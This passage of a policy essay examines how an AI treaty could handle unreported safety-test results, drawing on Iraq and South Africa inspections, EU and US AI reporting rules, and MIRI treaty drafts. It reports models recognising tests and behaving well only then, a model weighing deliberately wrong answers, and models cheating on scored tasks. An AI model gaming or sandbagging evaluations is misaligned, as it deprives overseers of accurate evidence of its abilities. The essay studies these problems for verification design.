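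The inspectors still had reason to be suspicious. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, so a government that trusted Iraq would have misjudged its intentions. But a plan to build weapons later is different from a hidden stockpile, and the material balance couldn't detect the plan.

### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

Iraq may also have wanted some doubt to remain. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. They call this policy "deterrence by doubt" and model when it makes sense.

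In their model, a small power can pay for a weapons programme that may or may not succeed, and a big power then decides whether to attack. Inspections are cheap and always accurate, so by Grossman's logic the small power should reveal whether it is armed. It may still refuse, because either finding can provoke an attack. An opportunistic big power will attack if the small power proves that it is unarmed. If the small power proves that it is armed, the big power may conclude that its leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, and attack for that reason. The model therefore has one equilibrium in which the small power refuses inspection whether or not it is armed, and another with full disclosure.

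Ambiguity can also reduce the incentive to build weapons. If nobody can see the weapons, a normal leader gains from building them only when

p × σ × γ > k

Suppose a weapons programme costs 2 (k), has a one-half chance of success (σ), and would reduce the damage from an attack by 10 (γ). Building is then worthwhile only when the chance of being attacked (p) is above 40%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the big power's leader would attack a state known to be unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that when inspections reveal everything, the small power always tries to arm, in the range of costs they study. When inspections reveal nothing, some opportunists hold back for fear of a secret weapon. The chance of attack can then settle at 40%, where a normal leader of the small power builds only some of the time.

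If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power is better off with the ambiguity. If they are cheap, ambiguity does little to discourage building them, and an opportunistic big power prefers inspections. Even then, demanding inspections makes the small power more likely to arm.

This is a serious objection to punishing silence, but it fits Iraq only loosely. The model has two players, while Iraq faced at least two enemies. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iran was the main reason Saddam valued these weapons, but the United States led the demand for inspections. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a later model, fits better because it includes one adversary that attacks weak states and another that attacks states building up their strength. A state in that position has to weigh the penalty for silence, which is the only part a treaty controls,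 against its fear of the neighbour.

It is also unclear how deliberate Iraq's ambiguity was. The government formally declared that it had no banned weapons, which would have undercut any attempt at deterrence, and it let the inspectors back in. Saddam's wish to seem dangerous might explain why he didn't do more to end the doubts, but it doesn't explain the missing anthrax, which Taha's staff kept quiet about because they feared the regime.

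### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before inspectors arrived, but with a much better outcome. It dismantled its six nuclear devices before joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. That September it accepted full IAEA safeguards and declared its nuclear facilities and material. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA's members then asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

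The IAEA team met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992 and asked for the plants' historical operating and accounting records. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and this disclosure complicated the team's work. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on safeguards at the agency, described wide cooperation from the authorities, including access to closed plants and operating archives. The agency found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme had survived.

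South Africa's records were not complete either. *South Africa* (2023), an archived notice from the time, reported that the country claimed to have destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and computer software. But South Africa had kept the enriched uranium and the records of the plants that made it, so inspectors could calculate how much uranium the plants should have produced and compare that with what was in storage. They could not do the same for Iraq's anthrax because Iraq had poured away the equivalent evidence.

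The politics also helped, since South Africa was leaving its isolation and no foreign government was threatening to invade. Even so, it kept quiet about the bombs for well over a year after joining the treaty, which did not oblige it to reveal past weapons work. An article hosted by the website France Génocide Tutsi reports that Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared that an earlier admission would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. He also mentioned the country's political strife. Stumpf had an interest in making the delay look reasonable, but if he was right, the harsh treatment of Iraq made South Africa slower to disclose.

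AI test records are more like Iraq's anthrax than South Africa's uranium, because a deleted log leaves nothing for inspectors to measure. A state can rerun the test if it still has the same version of the model, but if it has deleted or retrained that version, it can offer only its word. Even an intent requirement like the one in American courts might not protect a state that had deliberately destroyed both weapons and paperwork, as Iraq did. By 2003 Iraq could satisfy the inspectors only with documents it said it no longer had or weapons that no longer existed. Even an innocent party cannot rebut a presumption once it has lost its records, unless the rule accepts other proof.

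## What current AI reporting rules require for each test

European and Californian rules already require the largest AI developers to keep some records of their safety tests, so these developers would find it easier than Iraq did to rebut a presumption. The rules apply to companies, whose reports go to a regulator or the public. An AI treaty would need similar reports from governments, with more detail about each test.

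### The European model report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them for "systemic" risks, meaning dangers that come with very capable models and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. This is an adverse presumption, but it depends on the amount of computing used, not on whether the developer stayed silent about a test.

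Developers can meet their duties under the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code normally requires a signatory to send a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe the tasks, the scoring, and what the developer did to bring out the model's full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

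The developer decides which results are "relevant", so it might leave out a run on an old version of the model, or one it considers faulty. The Code also requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, for instance after a set amount of training, but doesn't expressly require the developer to report each one. The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations under the Code, including the results, for at least ten years after release, so the AI Office could probably get the result of a lighter test if it knew to ask for it.

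The results can also arrive late. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to contain test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them. Only national security law can justify redacting the AI Office's copy. That exception is narrow for a company, but a government that writes its own secrecy laws could use it to redact almost anything.

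The Code also requires signatories to test their models, so they can't avoid reporting by running no tests. They must evaluate them for four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The tests must draw out dangerous abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse the model could. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Some duties don't apply if a model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, but the developer must run simpler benchmarks to show this.

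Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer for, among other things, giving incomplete information in answer to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers' duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

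The Code does not treat a missing result as a bad one. The presumption it creates favours the developer, because EU regulators will take adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The closest the Code comes to counting missing evidence against a developer is its rule on outside testers. A developer that can't find qualified testers must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release, but it makes that judgement itself.

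The Code handles missing information better in its rules on serious incidents. A developer that doesn't yet have some of the required information must say so in its incident report. The model report has no equivalent instruction.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves much more to the developer. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety frameworks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Each developer's framework also describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to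 need a new report.

California's legislators wrote that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no standard form for reporting a test. It allows a summary to cover 40 runs in one sentence without giving the number of attempts or the scoring rule.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. A developer that made no assessment apparently has nothing to send, since the law doesn't mention a nil return. Internal use matters because companies use and test their most advanced models for weeks or months before release (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, for example, was available internally for at least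 six weeks before the company announced it.

SB 53 creates a limited duty to test, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. If it has promised a biological-weapons test in that framework, skipping the test is a violation. But this gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would still have scored 54%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

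The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and kept assessments of internal use from the public. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. Such a company might rather pay than publish a damaging result, though it would also have to consider its reputation.

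The law has other ways to deter omissions. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. This could cover a summary that leaves out the one alarming test. The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents, and who are most likely to know about a missing test, if they report a violation. The amendments removed this protection for contractors, who may have run the test.

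A company that redacts its report must explain why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. These requirements help only with redactions, because if the company never mentions a test, readers have no blacked-out passage to ask about.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The state legislature copied California's list of what a developer must summarise about its tests. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for later ones, down from $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

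New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. This resembles the "no data, no market" rule for European chemicals, but the statement need only list the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state office that receives the statement prescribes its form and might be able to ask for more information.

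The Group of Seven (G7) has a voluntary alternative, the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run since 2025. It is a questionnaire about how an organisation finds and manages risks, so a company can complete it without reporting any test scores.

| Rule | Tests covered | Recipient | Duty to test | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
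| EU Code and AI Act | Results relevant to systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Yes, for four named dangers | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Assessments under the developer's own framework | Public; state emergency office for internal use | Only what the framework promises | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Public; state financial regulator for internal use | Only what the framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |
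| G7 Hiroshima framework | No required results for individual tests | Public | None | None |

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report every test run, and none presumes that an unreported test went badly. Sofi (2026) goes further in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, arguing that no law specifically addresses companies' tests for weapons risks. That is a fair description of the California and New York laws, which mention such weapons but don't specify any tests. But it overlooks the EU Code, under which test results on chemical and biological weapons should reach the AI Office. The AI Office isn't a weapons inspectorate, however, and the OPCW, which is, has no power to make a company show it anything.

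### How completely developers fill in a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary standard, has much more precise requirements than any of these laws. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. Readers can then distinguish details kept secret for safety from details that are simply missing, which would be very useful in a treaty if both rivals could find a body they trusted.

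In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models released that spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually judged each test independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

Seven of the 23 criteria counted were not even partly met by any report. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For its best-reported test, Claude's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria. OpenAI's best figure was 11 of 20, and Google's was 5 of 19.

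These three reports were among the most detailed available, so the average developer probably did worse. They predate both STREAM and the start of the EU's duties, so they may be a poor guide to how companies fill in a compulsory form. Most of the gaps look easy to close, since at least one company had already met 16 of the criteria in full or in part.

STREAM assesses only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer that ran ten tests but reported only one could get full marks if it described that one perfectly.

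### A form for one test run

A treaty template would need STREAM's detail and a complete list of runs. The form below covers one test run.

| Field | What the state enters | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Run number and dates | The next number in an unbroken series | Runs that disappear |
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact file, and whether anyone uses or sells that version | Testing a weaker version |
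| Safeguards | On, off or reduced | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Tools and computing | Software, internet access, time and computing power allowed | Handicapping the model |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether the score uses the average or the best | Hiding what persistence achieves |
| Scoring rule | The rule fixed before the run, including how it treats cheating | Choosing a rule to suit the result |
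| Result | The score, its margin of error and a human comparison | False precision |
| Status | Completed, failed, abandoned or records lost, with the reason | Calling a bad run a technical fault |
| Redactions | What is missing, why, and who has seen the original | Using secrecy to hide a bad score |

The fingerprint in the second field is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. McCaslin and colleagues require a developer that tested only an earlier version to estimate how much the released version differs from it. A treaty should require the same, because a model can improve considerably between a test in March and its release in June.

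The safeguards field matters because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses every question about pathogens gets a low score, but a user who finds a way around the refusals may still learn a great deal from it. McCaslin and colleagues note that versions with safeguards sometimes score higher than those without, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages the model's abilities. The form should therefore ask for results both with and without safeguards.

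The number of attempts can greatly change a test result. If a model gives useful help on 5% of tries, and each try is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

A state could also make a model appear safe by repeating the whole test and reporting only the lowest score. An example in STREAM treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a model's true score is 65%, but chance typically moves the result by about 5 points. The lowest of ten scores will be about 57% on average, which is below the threshold. An unbroken series of run numbers would reveal the other nine runs.

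A good score also means less if the model knows it is taking a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that thinks its coding model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned model did so on 1% of tasks at random, 1,000 clean tests would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the model can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, the clean tests leave the chance at 50%. The paper cites a case in which Claude 3.7 correctly worked out that it was being tested and considered giving wrong answers, but decided against it. The state should therefore attach any sign that the model recognised the test.

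### Why the scoring rule needs its own field

The same test runs can produce very different results. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

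Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. The model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, is therefore below this length under the first rule and above it under the other two. When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in scoring can multiply the horizon.

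A state that wants its model to look harmless would choose the 11 hours, a company selling the same model might prefer the 270, and neither would be lying. Requiring all three figures is better than fixing one rule in advance, because there are arguments for each rule. A cheating model has not done the task, but finding a way to cheat may take the kind of skill that worries a rival. Reporting all three adds very little work, because an evaluator can calculate them from the same records without running the test again.

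The answer format can also affect the result. In OpenAI's report on o3, the model picked one correct answer per question on a virology test and scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have been near their ceiling, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this was not concealment. Still, a reader of the first report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

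### Where a test run begins and ends

This form works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one run. Testing a model used to take a team of people, but much of it is now automated. If a developer saves a version of its model every day for 90 days, and a program gives each version 20 tests, five times each, that makes 9,000 runs for a model that may never be released. If each run costs $50 in computing and a person needs two hours at $100 an hour to fill in the form, the paperwork costs four times as much as the test. Even a developer with nothing to hide would then have a reason to test less often.

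The EU Code avoids this burden by holding the frequent tests to a lower standard, but it doesn't provide a way to count runs. Its glossary describes a model evaluation only as a technique for assessing risk, and lets "model" refer to whichever versions the context requires. This makes sense for judging the danger of a family of models, but a count of runs has to refer to one exact file.

A practical treaty rule would have two levels. The testing software would fill in most of the form for every run, with almost no extra work, and people would write a full report only for versions sold or used outside the test programme. A run would begin when the model receives its first question, much as the reporting duty for American drug trials begins with the first patient. It would end when the last answer is scored or someone stops the run. A run that crashed after three questions would stay in the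 log with a code for the reason, as in the Kyoto Protocol's inventories.

States could still try to get around this in several ways, most simply by calling a run a pilot. Real pilots are useful, because testers often find that a question is faulty or that the software has cut off the model's answers. But a state could keep "piloting" until it got a score it liked. If a run counted only after, say, 10% of the questions, the state could run 9% at a time. It is safer to count every run from the first question and let the state explain later why a result means little.

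It is harder to stop a state from renaming a test. The state could change a few questions in an agreed biology test, call it a product-quality check and leave it off the form. The definition should therefore cover any run that uses the agreed questions or measures the same ability, whatever the state calls it. States will dispute what counts as the same ability, since a hospital's test of medical knowledge overlaps with a test of knowledge about pathogens.

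A state could also split one test into several. Suppose a model scores 30, 40, 50, 80 and 90 on the five equal parts of a test, with higher scores more dangerous. The average is 58. If the state treats each part as a separate test and leaves out the last two as pilots, the average falls to 40. Splitting can also hide whether the model can carry out all the steps in order, which may matter most. The treaty would have to define the smallest unit that counts as a test, and require states to report the results of any separately run part along with the rest.

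Each state could send the treaty body a fingerprint of its log every day. The fingerprint would reveal no results, but inspectors who later saw the log could use it to check whether anyone had altered or deleted records. It would not help them detect a test that someone ran on another computer and never entered in the log.

### Whether the new duties have changed how much developers test

The AI laws are too recent to show whether they change how much companies test. New York's law is not yet in force, and the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. The published audits don't show this either, because they examine what a report or framework contains and don't count tests. If companies describe more tests in 2027 than in 2025, they may be testing more or only reporting more of what they already did.

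A comparison group like the one in the drug studies would also be hard to find, because the same few AI companies are subject to both the European and the American rules. Smaller developers have lighter duties in California, but they differ from the largest ones in too many other ways to be a useful comparison.

The economic models suggest where to look for reduced testing. In Europe, the duty to test should protect tests for the four named dangers, so any reduction would probably appear first in voluntary tests for other dangers or in the quality of the required ones. In California, companies might remove enforceable promises from their safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, so outsiders can at least see when a company drops a promised test.

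## How the rules could be written into an AI agreement

Company reporting rules don't specify what one government should conclude when another doesn't report a test. Researchers have drafted many of the mechanisms an AI treaty would need, but they haven't settled this question either.

### What existing proposals contain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It wrote a full treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, well below the amount used to train today's most advanced models. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a state must send its training code to a new international agency and give the agency's staff supervised access to the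 data. The agency may refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. States must also declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and update the list at least every 90 days.

MIRI's draft contains several adverse presumptions, though none concerns safety tests. If someone trains a model above the limits without permission, the parties are to assume the aim is superintelligence. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. When the agency can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off.

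MIRI's draft also sets default outcomes for some failures to respond, but not for a state that gives no information about a safety test. An amendment recommended by the agency's council counts as approved if no state rejects it within 90 days. If the agency doesn't answer a training report or ask for more time within 30 days, the state has the agency's approval. MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), instead requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a lack of response counts as a refusal.

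MIRI's first draft largely avoids the problem of unreported tests by having the agency do the testing. Agency officials may evaluate any declared model at the agency's own facilities or in monitored data centres, and other governments may get only a summary of the results. The agency can manage this testing when the treaty bans the most powerful models. If a treaty allowed them, the agency would have much more to test and would probably have to rely on tests by the developers.

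The draft also provides ways to detect what a state omits. The agency can inspect a suspected site if a majority of its 15-member council agrees, and the state must then open the site within 24 hours. Any one country can face 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers who report violations, including false declarations, are entitled to protection from retaliation and to asylum for themselves and their families.

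In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the chance of misuse. They don't think states can yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. A duty to report safety tests needs both kinds of checking, because sending a result is a form of knowledge sharing, while proving that no other test took place means accounting for computations inside data centres.

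This is an example of what Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can easily show that its model has an ability, but it is much harder to show that the model lacks one or that no team is doing a certain kind of work. They suggest starting from what states declare and looking for omissions by other means. They also suggest making use of the limited supply of computing power, since the more of it a state accounts for, the less is left for hidden work. They present the burden of proof as a practical difficulty and leave the detailed rules to negotiators, so they don't specify what to infer from a state's silence.

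### A term chosen to make someone speak

Penalty defaults in contract law closely resemble the adverse presumption. When a contract doesn't cover some event, a court has to fill the gap. The scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the court should sometimes choose a term that one party dislikes, rather than the term most people would have wanted. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that the threat of such a term is meant to make parties reveal information by agreeing on something else.

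The usual example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the lost profits, because nobody had told it they were at stake. A miller who wants better protection must therefore say how much he stands to lose, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

An AI treaty could set its default against the state that owns the model, since that state can most easily find out how the model behaves. The comparison with the miller is imperfect, because he knows roughly what an idle mill costs him and only has to tell the carrier, whereas a state may have to test its model first and must then prove the result. A state may also accept an unfavorable presumption to avoid revealing more, just as a miller may keep quiet if he expects the carrier to overcharge him. Boardman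 notes that scholars still dispute which existing rules, if any, are penalty defaults, so the idea is better as a guide to drafting than as evidence that such rules work.

### What triggers the presumption

The simplest trigger for an adverse inference is a missing report on a test from an agreed list. The treaty body only has to compare the list with the reports it has received, and it doesn't need to know whether the state hid the result or never ran the test. But the rule then covers only the listed tests. States would argue over the list, and it would omit dangers that nobody foresaw. Some governments would also need money or outside testers to comply.

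A missing field is harder to handle. The presumption that a model is dangerous could apply only when a state leaves out one of the few fields needed to make sense of a result, such as the model version, the safeguards or the score. If other fields were missing, the treaty body would send the form back to be completed. This would prevent a state from avoiding the presumption by omitting the score, without treating a model as dangerous because an official forgot a date.

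MIRI's rule on broken chips is a useful model for missing records. A missing test log would count against the state until the state accounted for it, and nobody could delete a log without giving notice. Such a rule might have stopped Iraq from destroying its weapons and paperwork in private. The rule would be harsh on a state that lost logs to a server failure, but a state could protect itself by depositing an encrypted copy with the treaty body and keeping the only key.

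### How bad the presumed result should be

If a state doesn't report a result, a treaty could presume a cautious score, as Kyoto's reviewers did with missing emissions data, or the worst possible score. Presuming a cautious score leads to smaller errors, but a state has nothing to gain by hiding a result if the treaty presumes the worst.

For many AI tests, it may be better to presume a category than a score. If a state doesn't report a model's cyber test results, the model would count as capable of serious cyberattacks, and the state would have to guard it accordingly. Other governments would only have to apply the rules for that category, whatever they believed about the model's actual abilities.

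A state that does not report a test result should also face slightly worse consequences than one that reports the worst result. If the consequences are the same, a state whose model fails the test gains nothing by reporting the failure and may prefer to keep the details to itself. The added consequence could be an additional inspection.

### Who decides, and how a state can answer

MIRI's two versions differ most on who decides. In the first, the council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none has a veto. In the second, by Scher and colleagues, the council consists of only the United States and China, at least initially, and every proactive decision requires consensus, including approving challenge inspections. The second version is more realistic about power but much worse for enforcement, because either country appears able to block an inspection of itself.

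A treaty can prevent a state from vetoing the presumption against it by making a missed deadline trigger the presumption automatically and requiring a consensus to lift it. Under a similar WTO rule, a dispute ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But if lifting the presumption required a consensus, a rival could block that even after the state had reported a good result. Technical staff should therefore lift the presumption instead, once they have confirmed that the report is complete and the score is below the danger threshold.

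Staff shouldn't decide on serious sanctions, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks compliance but mainly leaves enforcement to states, usually by reporting to the Security Council. The same division would suit an AI treaty because it keeps politics out of deciding whether a form arrived, although governments' responses could still be political.

The state also needs a realistic way to answer. MIRI's first draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to clarify it. Five days is enough time to find a file but not to run a demanding test, so a treaty should set separate deadlines for providing files and running tests.

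If the original log no longer exists, the state should be able to repeat the test. To make this possible, it would have to keep a sealed copy of every model version covered by the treaty, which costs very little compared with training one. The treaty body would already hold each version's digital fingerprint, so it could detect a substitute. A clean result on the repeat would have to be enough to rebut the presumption, even without the original log. Otherwise the state, like Iraq, would have no way to clear itself. A repeat, like the original test, can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested.

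### Results that a state wants to keep secret

Some states will have real secrets and others will claim secrecy to hide a bad result, so some form of confidential review seems unavoidable.

Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that rival states would build, inspect and guard together, where neither could read the other's data. A state claiming secrecy could bring its test log there. A program that both sides had examined would check that the log matched a fingerprint deposited earlier, and then report only whether the score crossed the danger threshold. Nobody has built such a centre, and Harack and colleagues list a plan for one among the research still needed.

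A human panel could start sooner than a program that answers a fixed question. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes that a jointly trusted group assess sensitive claims about how a state might evade monitoring, and publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but not its methods. A similar panel could assess test results and, unlike the program, judge whether the test was any good. The disadvantage is that panel members would remember the sensitive information they read.

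The treaty would also have to say whether the presumption applies during the review. If a claim suspends it, states will use claims to gain time, and a developer may need only a few weeks to release a model. Allowing one short suspension per model would limit this abuse without punishing governments that have real secrets.

### What follows from silence

Daley argues for escalating consequences that the parties agree in advance, such as closer inspection or a suspension of mutual market access. If a test were missing, the treaty body could first ask the state about it, then require a repeat test with foreign witnesses. If the state refused, it would face more frequent inspections and could then lose benefits such as access to chips. Each step gives a state that made an honest mistake a chance to correct it. But a slow sequence is dangerous if the model is already in use, so a treaty might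 forbid its release or export until the state supplies the missing tests.

The most severe steps shouldn't depend on a presumption. MIRI's first draft permits sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, where there is credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. It would also have the parties assume this aim whenever a state exceeds the training limits without permission. A government considering an attack would therefore need evidence of the training run but not of its purpose. MIRI regards superintelligence as so dangerous that waiting for evidence of the purpose could be fatal. After the Iraq war, many governments would think the risk of error too high. A missing safety test is also far weaker evidence of this aim than an illegal training run.

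### One missing cyber test under three packages

For example, suppose a state has reported all its results on a new model except those for cyberattack. An honest cyber test would cost it 5, and it thinks the model has a one-in-four chance of failing. If other countries treat the model as a cyber danger, lost exports and extra security will cost the state 40.

One possible treaty has only a reporting duty. A state that tests a model and hides a failure has a 10% chance of a sanction worth 100. Another treaty has only a presumption of failure if a state reports nothing about cyberattacks. Any cyber test satisfies it, so the state can run an easy one that every model passes, at a cost of 1. A third treaty names the cyber test on a short list, requires every state to run it, and treats a missing report as a failure, which leads to an extra inspection that costs the state 5.

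| | Reporting duty alone | Presumption alone | Listed test plus presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cost of running no test | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| Average cost of an honest test and report | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Cheapest course | Don't test (0) | Run the easy test (1) | Run the listed test (15) |
| If the model has already failed an honest test | Hide it (10 on average, against 40) | File the easy test instead (1, against 40) | Report it (40, against 45) |

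With the honest test, the state loses 15 on average because it spends 5 on the test and has a one-in-four chance of losing 40. Under the reporting duty alone, the state could also test and hide a failure, but it would lose 7.5 on average, which is still worse than not testing. This is the same problem as in the earlier comparison of four disclosure rules, except that the presumption alone now fails too, because the state can escape it with a worthless test.

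The extra 5 in the third treaty makes testing slightly better than silence even for a state that is nearly sure of failing. Without it, a state that put its chance of failure above 87.5% would skip the test, because it would expect to lose more from an honest test than the 40 it would lose by silence. But the consequences have to matter to the state. If a state has little to export and doesn't much mind inspectors, so that both losses are a tenth as large, it loses 4.5 by silence and 6 by testing honestly. It then runs only the easy test, and only under treaties where that test is enough.

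False accusations arise differently under each treaty. With only a reporting duty, a rival's intelligence agency may mistake another activity, such as a military exercise or a company's quality check, for a hidden test. The state then has to prove that no test happened. A treaty with only a presumption wrongly counts harmless models as dangerous when their owners lack the money or staff to test them. Under the third treaty, a model may count as dangerous because of a late form or a failed server, but the state can correct this by running the listed test in front of witnesses.

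The third treaty is the best of these for the listed test, but it doesn't help with other tests. If it also punished states for failing to report unlisted tests, it would discourage them from running those tests. A better rule might penalize a state over an unlisted test only if it hides a result that shows an immediate danger to others. Some states would still hide such results, and they would have a reason not to look for them. The list would therefore need regular revision, ideally without requiring a new treaty.

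### Proving that a test took place

An omission penalty is of little use if nobody can show that the state ran the test. The third treaty avoids this problem for listed tests, since a state that reports no result is in breach whether it hid the result or never ran the test. The problem remains for unlisted tests, and for the extra runs when a state secretly repeats a listed test until it gets a good score.

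Logs of computing use are the most common suggestion, but they work better for training than for testing. A cyber test might have 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model might read and write 250,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, for a total of 500 million tokens. A model that uses 100 billion of its internal parameters for each token performs about 200 billion operations per token, or 10^20 for the whole test. This is a hundredth of the smallest training run that MIRI would monitor. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips need about a week for a run of that size. The same chips could finish the test in under two hours at full speed, or perhaps a working day in practice, and a cluster of 16 is small enough to escape monitoring.

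Accounting for a state's chips doesn't solve this. If a state accounts for 99.9% of its 100,000 chips, the remaining 100 could still run the test many times a day. Electricity use reveals even less. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations. Logs are still worth having in the declared data centres where a state runs its best models, because moving a test elsewhere means copying a very valuable model to another site.

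The treaty body could also keep the test questions encrypted and release the key only when a state registered a run, so that every request left a record. Each run would need new questions, since a state could otherwise save the old ones and practise. This would be expensive, and a state could still practise on similar questions of its own, but the official score would be harder to manipulate.

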